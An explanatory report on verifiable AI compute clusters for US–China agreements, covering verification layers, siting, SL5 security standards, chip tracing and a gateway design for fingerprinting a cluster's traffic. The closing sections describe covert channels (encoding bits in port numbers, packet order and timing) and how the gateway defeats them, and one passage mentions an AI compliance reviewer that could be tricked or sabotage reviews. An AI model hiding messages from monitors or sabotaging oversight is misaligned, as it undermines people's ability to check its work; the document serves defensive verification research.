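# Verifiable compute clusters for AI research: building them, red-teaming them and choosing their first experiments

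## What a verifiable research cluster is and why it has been proposed

A verifiable research cluster is a large AI computing facility whose operator can prove to a distrustful outside party what ran on it, without handing over model weights or research secrets. Researchers in AI governance see it as a way to let AI research continue, or restart, under an agreement that limits that research. The test systems of 2026 are far smaller, consisting of a rack or a few servers.

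### The cluster, its workloads and the two parties

An AI cluster is built from chips designed for the matrix multiplications that make up a neural network's work. The common unit of computing capacity is the H100-equivalent, which is the capacity of one Nvidia H100 chip. Operators mount the chips in servers, often eight to a server, stack the servers in racks and connect them with a fast internal network so that thousands of chips can work on one job. Storage machines hold the data, the code and the finished models. In August 2026 IFP, an American think tank, put the price of a state-of-the-art server at hundreds of thousands of dollars and that of a rack-scale system at more than $3 million.

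A workload is any job that runs on the cluster. During training, the chips process data and adjust the model's weights, the billions of numbers that store what it has learned. During inference, the weights stay fixed and the model answers prompts, as a chatbot does. Research experiments use both. A researcher might change a training algorithm, train one small model with the change and one without, compare their test scores, and then delete both models.

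The prover is the party that operates the cluster and makes claims about its use. The verifier checks those claims without trusting the prover. Each claim has to be checkable, such as "only inference ran this month". *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI*, a 2026 post by the hardware engineering firm Amodo, gives two more examples: that the model in service is a specific one that has passed certain evaluations, and that a training run is following agreed code and data.

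In an ordinary data centre, the verifier would have little beyond the operator's own logs, which the operator could forge. Designs for a verifiable cluster therefore add equipment. Network taps copy the traffic on a cable without altering it. An egress limit physically caps the rate at which data can leave, so that stealing a model would take a very long time. Chips can supply attestations, signed statements about their identity and the software they are running. The verifier can also ask for recomputation, in which a sample of the declared work is rerun on a smaller, isolated set of machines (the verification cluster) to see whether the results match the record. After construction and before normal use, the cluster goes through commissioning, a series of checks and trial workloads, and then a pilot, a small first period of operation that tests the arrangements as well as doing research.

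### Why rivals need checks, and what checks can give away

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research organisation RAND, argues that a state that limits its own AI development while a rival carries on may end up at a strategic disadvantage. It will therefore refuse to limit itself unless it can tell whether the rival is complying. The paper adds that both American and Chinese lawmakers appear to have retreated from stricter domestic rules for fear of falling behind.

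Computing power is the obvious thing to check. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's June 2025 brief, *Verification of Frontier AI*, explains that frontier AI requires it, large installations are physically conspicuous, and chips cannot be copied the way data or algorithms can. Supply is also concentrated, with TSMC alone manufacturing about 90 per cent of the most advanced AI chips. The comparison with nuclear material is limited, however, because computing power is much more dual-use than fissile material, as *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) points out. The same chips can run a medical chatbot or train a weapons model, so counting them reveals very little about their use. The verifier has to learn what the chips did, which risks exposing secret information.

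The UN Scientific Advisory Board calls this problem the "transparency-security tradeoff" and notes that even a facility's location or capacity can reveal strategically sensitive information. *AI Verification* (Harack, 2026) describes a case in which both sides have private information that the test requires. Two governments agree to test new models for knowledge of biological weapons. The prover can't safely send its model to the verifier, because the verifier would then have a copy of the weights. Sending the test to the prover is also unsafe, because the questions may themselves contain weapons knowledge and the prover could train the model to pass them.

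Confidential computing, a feature of recent Nvidia chips, already offers part of a solution. It lets two parties run a program on their private data without revealing that data to each other. Both inspect the program beforehand, and it outputs only the result. The nonprofit OpenMined, the UK AI Security Institute and the AI company Anthropic have demonstrated an exchange of this kind. Harack thinks the method is good enough for commercial models but would not rely on it against a determined effort by the United States or China. RAND's scale of protection runs from SL1, which protects against amateurs, to SL5, which is meant to protect against the best-resourced states. A treaty between great powers needs protection at the upper end of this scale.

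For secrets that sensitive, Harack suggests a neutral data centre overseen jointly by both sides, which is still only a design. The prover's own hardware would produce cryptographic commitments as it runs. These are short fingerprints that identify data without disclosing it. The prover would later bring the data to the neutral site, where the fingerprints would show whether it was the original and the test would be run.

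### Why research is harder to verify than inference

An operator may claim that a cluster only serves one declared model. In that case the weights do not change, and the same prompt under the same settings should give the same answer, apart from small numerical differences. A verifier who holds a fingerprint of the weights can check a sample of the recorded answers by recomputing them from their prompts, and this check changes little from day to day.

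Research has no such regularity. A team may rewrite its code several times a day, and most jobs are new. Recomputation can still show that the declared code produced the declared result, but not what the code was for. For example, an experiment on making a model more honest and one on making it learn faster may train the same network on similar amounts of text, with the same matrix multiplications and similar power draw.

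Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, reaches a similar conclusion about automated classifiers that infer the type of workload from signals such as power draw and memory traffic. They could help enforce a plain ban on training, but most realistic definitions of forbidden research are more complicated. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* proposes hashing and timestamping everything that enters or leaves a data centre, so that a prover could later show that the declared workloads account for the traffic. It does not address whether those workloads comply with the rules.

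A person or a program therefore has to read the code. Scher discusses an AI reviewer that would screen code, experiment logs and research documents and report only what bears on compliance. Inspectors would need proof that the right review took place every time, and reason to believe that the reviewer was competent, hard to trick and not sabotaging the process. Registering research plans in advance would catch accidental breaches, but the later effects of research are hard to predict from a plan.

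AI research also often needs little compute. Scher cites an analysis by Barnett of the algorithmic innovations behind two large models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. About half took fewer than 8 H100-equivalents to develop, or less than roughly 10<sup>21</sup> operations in total. Eight H100s, each running at 40 per cent of its peak speed of about 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second, can perform that many in under four days. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size in the world. Baker and colleagues, by contrast, confine their analysis to the use of thousands of chips over several months.

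A verifiable research cluster cannot show that no forbidden research is happening elsewhere. The case for it is that a covert team would sooner or later want a large machine to test its ideas, because many ideas that do well at small scale fail at large scale, and some of the most consequential innovations bring different gains at different scales. If inspectors review the training on all large machines for unfamiliar methods, the team cannot use one without risking exposure. Scher counts this review among the most valuable of the 28 mechanisms in the paper, but acknowledges that it does not cover a secret data centre big enough to do its own training.

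Automating research weakens the contrast with inference. A capable model can think up an algorithm and write the code to test it using only inference, so a cluster that ran nothing but inference for a month could still have spent that month on forbidden research. To detect this, the verifier would also have to monitor prompts and outputs, which users can disguise. It is comparatively easy to check which model ran, but checking what it was working on is about as hard as checking any other research.

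### A map of the methods

Baker and colleagues divide verification into four parts. The verifier has to establish that declared models and outputs were produced as claimed, that they have the required properties (such as a certain evaluation result), that known data centres did no undeclared work, and that nobody is hiding other data centres or large scattered collections of chips. A verifiable research cluster can help with the first three for its own machines, but it is of little use against hidden data centres.

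The paper proposes six largely independent layers of verification for the whole task, so that a cheater would have to defeat several at once.

| Layer | How it works | In its favour | Against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in the chips | Chips log traces of their own activity for confidential analysis | The closest view of what a chip does | Unsolved technical problems; untrusted suppliers; insecure chips may need replacing |
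| Network taps | Devices that both sides have vetted copy the data passing between chips and compare it with the declared use | Can fit existing chips | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware around the chips |
| Analogue sensors | Power meters and similar devices estimate total computation; trusted machines rerun samples of the declared work | Can fit existing chips | Unsolved technical problems; probably needs separate trusted clusters |
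| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations through protected channels | Simple, with precedents, ready now | Depends on how many people know of the violation and how loyal they are |
| Interviews of personnel | Inspectors look for inconsistencies between accounts | Simple, with precedents | Depends on how well people lie |
| National intelligence | Agencies collect evidence by human, cyber and signals methods | Needs no cooperation from the other side | Adversarial, and hard for third parties to confirm |

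Baker and colleagues argue that each layer could verify compliance by itself if fully built. They base this on a literature review and 18 expert interviews, and their paper had not yet been formally peer reviewed. But they say the three layers that depend on chips and devices will probably remain open to circumvention until research on them has made substantial progress. The three that depend on people could start sooner, but their effect is uncertain. They also warn that verification without restraint could leak secrets, hinder innovation and concentrate power.

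### Who wants it, and for what

The most ambitious use is in an agreement between the United States and China. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, drafted one in which a coalition led by the two countries would restrict both the scale of AI training and dangerous AI research. The draft distinguishes banned research from controlled research, which may continue under monitoring. A verifiable cluster would be an obvious place for controlled research. It could also be useful when the restrictions end. They are meant to last until development can proceed without the dangers that prompted them, and a government that then allows research to resume will want to see that its rival has resumed only what they agreed on.

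Domestic regulation is a weaker reason to build such a cluster. IFP thinks a government may already be able to enforce rules on its own companies by threatening legal action, without new technology. But American companies would then carry a burden that their Chinese competitors did not. Harack sees more value in verification for the companies themselves, which could use it to give auditors deeper access to their models and show customers which model they were dealing with.

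The demand grew much stronger in July 2026, when more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies signed a letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", meaning development in which AI systems do the research. IFP examined the letter's reasoning and found empirical support for the claim that companies are approaching full automation of AI research, but found that the claims about serious risk, and about pacing as the remedy, rested more on qualitative argument. It still recommended preparation, because governments that wanted a reliable agreement now would have to rely on large-scale inspections or shut data centres down, and "pacing" might then mean a pause in practice. Public opinion leans the same way as the signatories. *How could the US and China verifiably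 slow AI?* (josefely, 2026) cites an AP-NORC poll from early October in which 64 per cent of American adults thought AI was developing too fast.

The two governments have moved more slowly. The Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026) reports that talks in Switzerland in 2024 went badly, with the Chinese side treating runaway AI as an academic worry and turning the conversation to export controls. Jake Sullivan, then the US national security adviser, told the paper that Beijing naturally sees any American proposal for limits as "a trap". In November 2024, the two countries agreed to keep AI out of nuclear command. Interest in talks revived in spring 2026, after Mythos, a powerful Anthropic model, alarmed both governments. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the two presidents agreed on the channel in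 September. Experts quoted in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* expected it to handle warnings about incidents but not to lead to comprehensive governance.

By mid-November the notification mechanism was still not operational, according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026), though the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said that the two sides would also discuss sharing ways to test advanced systems. The US meanwhile tightened its own rules. From 16 November, overseas data centres that serve companies in China and several other countries have to identify their end users, according to The Korea Times' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026). The rule covers who is using the chips, which is much easier to establish than what they are computing.

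Three days later, at a summit in Shenzhen, Trump told Asia-Pacific leaders that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of superintelligence (The Daily Jagran, *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'*, 2026). He and Xi agreed that humans should stay involved in military decisions that use AI, but neither side has explained how this will work, according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026). The promise includes no means of verification, yet it is the closest the two governments have come to a limit on AI since the nuclear agreement of 2024. Specialists have made more progress on verification. On 24 November, *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), a paper by Chinese and Western researchers, discussed how the two countries could turn governance goals into checkable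 claims. It called for more research and testing of verification mechanisms, which differ widely in maturity.

### What exists today

IFP reports that barely 50 people worldwide work on technical AI verification, and calls even that figure optimistic. Amodo is building a pilot recomputation system with network taps on one rack of Nvidia H200 chips, while the startup Lucid Computing runs a testbed of H100 servers with a red team, a group authorised to try to defeat a system to find its weaknesses. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026), a November paper on recognising a workload from the current a chip draws, describes a smaller experiment, with measurements taken on a single accelerator card, an H200 NVL.

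A fully verifiable data centre was still only a recommendation in IFP's August report, and IFP expected that a complete prototype would require a series of pilot projects. Estimates of how long the remaining work will take vary widely. In the Oxford-led survey *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) judged that states could verify rules on data-centre AI within a few years if they made a serious effort, including installing special-purpose hardware and building a data centre that both sides had verified. Among the experts whom the UN Scientific Advisory Board consulted about verification hardware for use between states, the most optimistic estimated that reaching production at scale would take two years and tens of millions of dollars, while the most pessimistic thought it was impossible.

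## Siting, building and securing the facility

The country that hosts a verifiable research cluster determines who can send inspectors and who could seize the machines. The facility's walls, cables and power supply determine what inspectors can later rule out. Some of the strongest security measures have to be installed during construction, and a few of them make verification harder.

### Whose territory

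Where to build frontier data centres is now a strategic choice as well as a commercial one, according to Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026). Governments therefore have to decide which assets and workloads can go to which jurisdictions before current investments become too costly to reverse. For a verifiable cluster, a second government is involved in that decision. The prover could build at home and admit foreign inspectors, or the two sides could use neutral ground, as in Harack's proposal for a jointly overseen data centre. They could also put each side's machines where the other could destroy them.

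This last idea comes from *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project, a group of forecasters, published in July 2026 as a recommendation, not a prediction. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), a blog post by a contributor to the scenario, explains the basic arrangement. In the scenario, the United States and China take joint control of the supply of new chips, trace the existing ones and move nearly all of them to licensed data centres called "whitesites", which the other country's auditors may inspect.

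Forethought's critique *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* describes a plan to put almost all American data centres in Mongolia and the Chinese ones in Canada. The chips would need encrypted "continue" messages from the rival country. If China detected a breach, it would stop sending the messages and destroy the American sites, and the United States could do the same to China's. The plan's name for this is Mutually Assured Compute Destruction. Each country would also keep some computers in "cold storage" beyond the rival's reach, divided in the same proportions as computing power before the deal (80 per cent American, 8 per cent Chinese and 12 per cent for everyone else). Each side would therefore expose mostly its newer machines to destruction by the other.

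Forethought doubts that the threat would work. Under the plan, the world's computing power grows about a hundredfold between 2030 and 2033, and the AI Futures Project estimates that every tenfold increase would make an intelligence explosion (a runaway process in which AI systems improve AI) about five times faster. A process that would have taken a year in 2030 could then take two weeks, so a verifier that needed several days to detect a breach might be too late. The cheating side could also prepare to defend its sites, so Forethought suggests keeping that side's military out of the host country and the surrounding area. Fear of retaliation, which discourages a first attack in nuclear deterrence, might here discourage the other side from punishing even a clear violation, because it would lose its own data centres in return.

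*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critique by another writer, raises the opposite worry that a government might use this power for reasons unrelated to AI. A country whose economy depended less on AI chips could gain by crippling everyone's chips. A dangerous advance in AI gives no signal as clear as a missile launch on radar, so each side would have to guess what might provoke the other to act. One of the plan's authors replied that even a loosely structured deal would be better than the present situation, and invited better proposals. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, argues that verification cannot produce a deal if one side finds the division of benefits unacceptable. The plan offers China access to algorithms and time to catch up, the concessions Washington is most likely to refuse.

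Placing sites within a rival's reach is a means of enforcement. A site in Mongolia would make a violation easier to punish but no easier to detect, and a pilot of a few racks would be worth too little for the threat of losing it to be much of a deterrent. The site would also be closer to the rival's intelligence services, increasing the risk of model weights being stolen. For a first research cluster, a neutral site or home territory with guaranteed access for inspectors looks more practical. *5 Plan A scenarios* includes a version in which everything is concentrated at a single world site. This makes monitoring easy, but physical control of the location becomes so valuable that the parties may fight over it.

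The risk of attack is also a reason to build far from cities. In a paper on deterrence, Eric Schmidt, Alexandr Wang and Dan Hendrycks expect states to sabotage a rival's bid for dominance in AI through espionage, cyberattacks or even strikes on data centres. They suggest building in remote places, as DatacenterDynamics reported in *Former Google CEO suggests building data centers in remote locations*.

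The cluster should have a building to itself, whichever country hosts it. A military tenant would give the host a reason to refuse entry, and Friedman lists the inspection of military-linked infrastructure among the questions any agreement would have to settle. Commercial tenants would be a problem for a different reason. The scheme in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O* requires the prover to account for all traffic on the building's outside link, which would include the data of a bank or video service that shared the link.

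Separation also protects the public's privacy. The critique of AI 2040 warns that optical taps on commercial AI services would make it technically trivial for governments to read what people ask their models. A building used only by research staff handles no queries from the public. Separation also makes it easier to support negative claims, such as "nothing else ran here". Harack and colleagues list the uneven burden of proof for such claims among the main difficulties of verification. One hidden job disproves the claim, but supporting it means accounting for every machine, which is easier when the building has fewer machines and tenants.

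### Comparing the building with its drawings

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has a procedure for a similar problem, called design information verification. Under its safeguards agreements, the agency receives a description of a nuclear facility's purpose, layout, capacity and flow of material before any nuclear material arrives. Inspectors then visit to compare the description with the building, and they continue verifying it through later alterations until the facility closes. The procedure lets them look for undeclared rooms and pipes while the structure is still open, and work out where measurements will be most useful.

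Harack and colleagues recommend a data centre that both sides have verified. This would need a counterpart, whose inspectors would look for undeclared halls, power feeds and cables. An unrecorded optical fibre would matter most, because it would bypass the network taps and the egress limit. Inspectors can trace cable routes far more easily before contractors close the floors and ceilings.

A site's power and cooling capacity roughly limits how many chips it can run. An H100, with its share of the server, network and cooling equipment, draws about 1.4 kilowatts, so a 100-megawatt site could supply around 70,000. If the operator declares 40,000, inspectors should ask what the remaining power is for. The reason may be innocent, such as a planned expansion, and inspectors would then know which empty hall to keep checking.

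Inspectors can use satellite images to start comparing a site with its owner's claims before they visit. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* studied Khazna's site in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, and xAI's Colossus in Memphis, Tennessee. It found inconsistencies between the companies' announcements and the activity visible in the images, and concluded that official timelines, permits and company publications were not enough on their own. Satellite images can show a new building or a power line but not what is in the racks.

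### Counting chips and tracing where they have been

The simplest way to inventory chips is to send inspectors. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes inspectors counting the chips in a data centre and installing cameras, mainly to make sure that declared chips do not leave. States could start this immediately if they were willing to admit inspectors. A more technical method has each chip, or a small processor beside it, prove its approximate location by answering signals from servers around the world. The response time limits how far the chip can be from each server. This method reveals less to inspectors but depends on a secret key inside the chip, and anyone who extracted the key could make the chip appear to be somewhere else.

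Both methods work better when chips are tracked from the factory, because inspectors who know a chip's origin, its buyer and every transfer in between can be more confident that nobody swapped it on the way. Plan A would require this tracking for the whole industry. According to Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, chip factories, buyers and data centres would have to register and accept inspections, and buyers would need permission to resell. The blogger guesses that the rules would raise chip prices by a few per cent.

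Existing chips are harder to trace. Astral Codex Ten reports the plan's estimate that the two governments could find 98.5 per cent of them, using customer records and the visibility of large sites. A comment on *Additional research for Plan A* quotes a related estimate that China could acquire between 0.1 and 1.4 per cent of the world's AI computing power without giving the United States unambiguous evidence, if it began diverting chips a year before the deal. The median estimate for a secret project was about 1.5 million H100-equivalents, before allowing for the chance of detection. These figures come from the plan's own models, and its authors say they disagreed among themselves about this part.

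Inside the cluster, inspectors would keep the inventory current with seals on the servers, cameras over the racks and a log of everyone who enters. None of these is conclusive alone. A skilled attacker may copy a seal, and a camera can show that a technician opened a server but not what the technician did to the circuit board. MIRI's *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, a design for checks between rivals, therefore uses seals, signing keys and chip "fingerprints" based on tiny manufacturing differences only alongside other defences.

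The design also separates the fast hardware that reruns workloads from the small, simple devices that record and compare data, so neither side has to trust the other's fast chips. Each side also has far less equipment to inspect closely, but somebody still has to look inside the small devices and at least some of the servers.

Hidden modifications could have been made earlier, at the supplier. Harris and Harris (2025) point out in *America’s Superintelligence Project* that American data centres rely on components made in China. Inspectors can examine a random sample of servers, but their chance of finding an altered one depends on how many an adversary has altered. If *m* servers are altered and inspectors examine a fraction *f* of the total, the chance of missing them all is about (1 − *f*)<sup>*m*</sup>, assuming that inspectors always detect the alteration when they examine an altered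 server.

Suppose there are 10,000 servers and inspectors open 300. If 100 are altered, the inspectors have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one. If only 10 are altered, the chance falls to about 26 per cent, and inspectors would have to open about 2,600 servers to bring it back to 95 per cent. A thorough examination may ruin a server, and each server costs hundreds of thousands of dollars, so examining even 300 could cost tens of millions. Sampling suits a verifier looking for hidden training capacity, because a large training run needs many machines. It is much less useful to a prover who fears that a single altered server could leak the prover's weights.

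Article VII of the draft treaty on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* lists inspectors, tamper-proof cameras, power measurements and reruns of declared work among the possible checks. If the inspecting agency decides that these cannot give enough assurance, the operator must turn the chips off and the agency must keep confirming that they are off.

### The five security levels

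RAND introduced its scale in the 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights*. Each level describes the strongest kind of attack a system could probably stop.

| Level | Attacks it should stop |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Attempts by amateurs |
| SL2 | Opportunistic attempts by professional hackers |
| SL3 | Operations by cybercrime syndicates, and theft by insiders |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions, such as major intelligence agencies |
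| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable of those institutions |

SL4 and SL5 differ largely in how much the attacker wants the target. At SL5 the defender has to assume that the attacker has years of preparation, state infrastructure and techniques well ahead of anything publicly known. A state would probably put that much effort into attacking a cluster that held a rival state's leading models.

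RAND designed the scale for an owner who wants to protect its models from theft. A verifiable cluster also has to protect the verifier, whose taps, cameras and seals are in a building that the prover, the party under suspicion, controls. An SL5 rating would therefore be a good measure of how secure the prover's weights are, but a poor measure of whether the prover could tamper with the evidence.

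### From a scale to a standard

RAND's levels describe a goal, but builders need specifications. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, based on input from 21 experts, found no security standard specifically for AI data centres. It recommended developing one in phases, starting from current best practice. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* compared existing standards with what AI facilities need. Monitoring tools that work in an office network may not handle the volume of data in an AI cluster, and operators hesitate to shut down a suspicious machine because idle chips are so expensive. Most standards also cover two areas too lightly: emanations, which are stray electromagnetic signals from which a nearby spy may recover data, and the control systems for power and cooling.

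The work on SL5 is the most ambitious. Thiergart (*Security*, May 2025) described a group of about 40 people from across the industry that aimed to make SL5 available to American AI companies within three years. She leads the group with Phil Reiner of the Institute for Security and Technology, which describes the project in *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*. The group has since added a technical track of 100 people, including government specialists and security engineers from frontier AI companies, according to the SL5 Task Force's *About* page.

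The SL5 Task Force published its first standard, the *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, in March 2026 and updated it in June. It contains 43 controls in ten families. It is an overlay on the US government's general catalogue of security controls, meaning a set of additions and changes for one particular use. This version concentrates on facilities, hardware and staff, because builders have to plan these years ahead if they want SL5 by 2028 or 2029. Some of the requirements approximate government capabilities and may need government help. Nevo, a co-author of the RAND report, goes further in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* and proposes a national programme to reach SL5.

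Other standards are at an earlier stage. In July 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) released *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (2026), a draft analysis of threats and security gaps. It implements the Trump administration's call for technical standards for high-security AI data centres, according to the legal briefing *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026). The agenda for a NIST (2026) workshop that month listed presentations on the SL5 overlay, a RAND standard for SL3 and a framework from CAISI, the US government's AI standards centre. Builders will probably have a choice of standards designed for different kinds of attacker, and a treaty would have to specify which one applies.

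### What SL5 adds, and how far away it is

One SL5 measure is that chips should run only authorised code and keep their memory isolated even if the rest of the server is hostile. The SL5 Task Force's *Security Architecture* explains where commercial products fall short. Nvidia's Blackwell chips depend on a protected area in the server's main processor for memory isolation and code checks, so an attacker who compromises that processor can weaken both. Commercial makers also exclude physical attacks from their threat models, which is a problem for a verifier because the prover has physical access to its own chips.

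An attacker might also extract secret data by combining several operations that are each authorised. The Task Force sees promise in Ascend-CC, a 2024 research design that excludes the main processor from the trusted equipment and checks the sequence of tasks on the chip. It is not yet clear that such checks are feasible for normal training, inference and research.

Other measures would change daily work. Under SL5, staff would move large volumes of data between sites on physical media rather than over a network. The SL5 Task Force's *Open Questions* says this could severely limit or prevent training across distant data centres, and asks for creative ways around it. It also lists doubts about whether chips that meet the hardware requirements will be available in time, so a builder who ordered everything today could have SL5 walls and vetted staff but no suitable chips.

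The security firm Lava Labs concluded in a report that an existing data centre design cannot serve as the blueprint for an AI data centre, according to SecurityWeek. It also found that chip shortages push some operators towards less suitable processors with weaker isolation.

### Where security and verification help each other

In *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability as a Data Center Security Property*, Aarne (2025) thinks designers should treat verifiability as one of a data centre's security properties. Aarne defines it as an operator's or user's ability to make verifiable claims to third parties about how the data centre is set up and what it is doing. Some of the parts, such as attestation and confidential computing, already exist. Aarne wants to extend verifiability to the whole building by adding tamper-evident cameras that outsiders can access and entry controls whose records they can check.

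AI companies have a commercial reason to want this, since they could show regulators that they were meeting their security requirements at any given moment and reassure customers whose work ran in a foreign data centre. In an international agreement, the parties might use the same system to prove that a model had certain safeguards or a certain architecture without disclosing its weights. According to Aarne's talk, some of the technology still needs research, and much of the rest lacks a precise standard. Governments cannot mandate a property or sign an agreement about it until they can specify it.

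Cameras and entry records matter more because someone with tools and time could tamper with the chips. An outside verifier who doesn't trust the owner therefore needs to know who has been alone with the chips. The owner can use the same records to guard against theft.

Restrictions on data transfer serve both parties too. Scher and Thiergart worry that a cheater could spread a forbidden training run across many modest sites of perhaps 5,000 chips each. A cluster that can exchange large volumes of data only on physical media would be almost useless for such a run. They also suggest using strong security to keep a model's weights inside one data centre, so that inspectors monitoring that site can see every use of the model.

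### Where they get in each other's way

Encrypting the traffic between machines prevents a spy who reaches a cable from reading it, but it also means that a network tap used for verification copies unreadable data. Cankaya reports in *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector* that about 40 people working on verification met at a workshop in Berkeley, where they found possible conflicts between network taps and SL5's requirements for encrypted traffic and discussed workarounds.

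One of three obvious ways to deal with the problem is for the tap to record the encrypted data and the prover to supply the keys later, in an isolated room, if the verifier selects that piece for checking. This fits MIRI's design, which separates the recording of evidence from its evaluation and checks only random samples. But the cluster would have to store the keys until the verifier's right to request them expired, and good security practice is to delete such keys quickly so that a later intruder cannot read earlier traffic. The prover would also have to commit to the keys at the start, because with some common encryption methods a sender can prepare a message that decrypts to different contents under different keys.

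The verifier could instead place the tap before the data is encrypted. This requires no stored keys, but it makes the tap an excellent target for spies, and the prover has to trust the tap completely. Or the operator could leave the internal traffic unencrypted and rely on guards and walls, which gives up a layer of defence that SL5 is supposed to provide. Stored keys seem the least bad choice for the connection to the outside world, which carries comparatively little data. The choice for traffic between the chips is still open.

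The encryption equipment may itself cause a dispute. The SL5 Task Force has not settled whether equipment certified to a public US standard is enough or the cluster needs "Type 1" devices, which the US National Security Agency certifies for classified information. The United States would be very unlikely to let Chinese inspectors open a Type 1 device. A verifier who could not examine the device would have to assume that any data might pass through it.

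SL5 also limits the building to staff the operator has vetted, but verification brings in visitors from the country the operator fears most. Every camera, tap and evaluation room gives intruders something else to attack. Participants in the Berkeley workshop thought the cyber capabilities of great powers were easy to underestimate. They singled out the challenges of moving confidential information into the verification facility and keeping each side away from the other's sensitive components.

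### Converting an old site or building a new one

Verification equipment is easier to add to an existing data centre than high security is. Cankaya estimates in *Research Note* that taps on the outside connections would cost less than 0.01 per cent of the data centre's upfront cost. Traffic between the chips is much heavier, and monitoring it would probably have to start gradually. The approach most of the Berkeley participants agreed on also uses devices outside the chips that installers can add later.

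Scher and Thiergart also think some deeper changes are feasible. Operators could restrict the connections between groups of chips, for example by giving 128 chips fast links to each other but a very slow link to everything else. The slow link would be enough for a model to answer text prompts, but too slow for the chips to contribute efficiently to a large training run. They also describe placing a secure processor beside each AI chip, in an enclosure that destroys the chip if somebody tampers with it. In 2024 they thought engineers could design and test one version in under two years and then fit it to existing chips.

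Inspectors from the other side did not see an old site being built or its cables installed, and many people may have handled its servers. With a new building, inspectors can check the plans before construction and track the chips from the factory, and the structure can be designed to meet SL5's physical requirements. IFP's *Special Compute Zones* proposes encouraging such construction in the United States by giving builders government help in return for security commitments.

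The drawback of a new building is the time it takes. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) estimates that a one-year delay would cost a typical 100-megawatt American data centre more than $500 million over its lifetime, or more than 5 per cent of its total value. At that rate, each month spent waiting for inspectors would cost around $40 million. A one-year delay would also move the United States from first to fifth in Carnegie's ranking of countries, behind the United Arab Emirates, Finland, Canada and India. Operators will therefore resist stopping construction for inspection at each stage, and inspectors would do better to work on site alongside the builders.

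Plan A would move existing chips into licensed buildings, which avoids waiting for new chips and gives inspectors a known structure, but doesn't address what happened to the chips before the move. A small pilot could instead use one hall on an existing site, with its own power supply, entrance and outside connection. Inspectors could watch builders fit it out and install newly made chips. The hall could not reach SL5 unless the rest of the site did too, and the operator would have to decide which models and research to risk there.

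## Recording what enters and leaves the cluster

A verifier that does not trust a cluster's chips can monitor its cables instead. Builders remove every connection to the outside world except a few monitored links, and the prover must be able to explain everything that crosses them. Code and data have to enter before the chips can do useful work, and results have to leave before anyone can use them. An undeclared job should therefore produce traffic that the declared jobs don't account for. The prover might still be able to hide its messages inside legitimate traffic, and most of the engineering goes into preventing that.

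MIRI's system overview, by Naci Cankaya, leaves the size of the island to negotiation. For inference, it could be as small as a few hundred chips, because one copy of a model fits inside and the copies don't need to communicate. In a large training run, the chips constantly exchange results, so the island would have to contain the whole run, or the verifier would also have to monitor the fast internal links. A research cluster does both kinds of work, so the natural boundary is the edge of the building.

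### The Secure Gateway Device, step by step

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya et al.) describes a detailed design for this boundary, called the Secure Gateway Device. All outside traffic passes through one gateway or several in parallel. The traffic usually arrives encrypted, so the gateway sits between the decryption equipment and the chips. Each packet of traffic has a payload (the content) and a header (addresses and other delivery information).

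Before any packet arrives, the two sides prepare a stock of random numbers. Some header fields need unpredictable values, because an attacker who could guess them might hijack the connection. But a side that chose the values alone could use them to encode a message, so the two sides use a coin-flip protocol. Each side's generator picks a value and sends the other side a commitment, which fixes the value without disclosing it. Both sides then reveal their values and combine them bit by bit, writing 0 where the bits match and 1 where they differ. If the prover picked 1011 and the verifier 0110, the result would be 1101. Neither side can steer the result, because each had to fix its value before seeing the other's.

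When a packet arrives, a component called an active warden overwrites the free header fields with these numbers and sets any padding to zero. It keeps a table of the original values so that replies still reach the right recipient. Without this step, a sender could transmit one bit per connection by choosing between two port numbers (part of a connection's address), or about 10 megabytes a day at 1,000 connections a second.

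A sender could also encode a message in the order of the packets, the gaps between them or slight changes to the light signal. The warden therefore briefly buffers packets and resends them as a fresh signal, in a fixed order and on a regular schedule.

A separate processor then calculates a hash of the payloads, which is a short fingerprint that changes if the data changes. Each hash covers an agreed number of packets. Suppose that number is 150, and the cluster sends one answer of 120 packets followed by another of 70. The first hash covers the whole first answer and the first 30 packets of the second, and the prover has to record this to reproduce the hash later. Smaller groups produce more hashes to store, but larger groups mean more work to rerun whenever the verifier checks a hash, up to a month of recomputation if a single hash covered a month's traffic.

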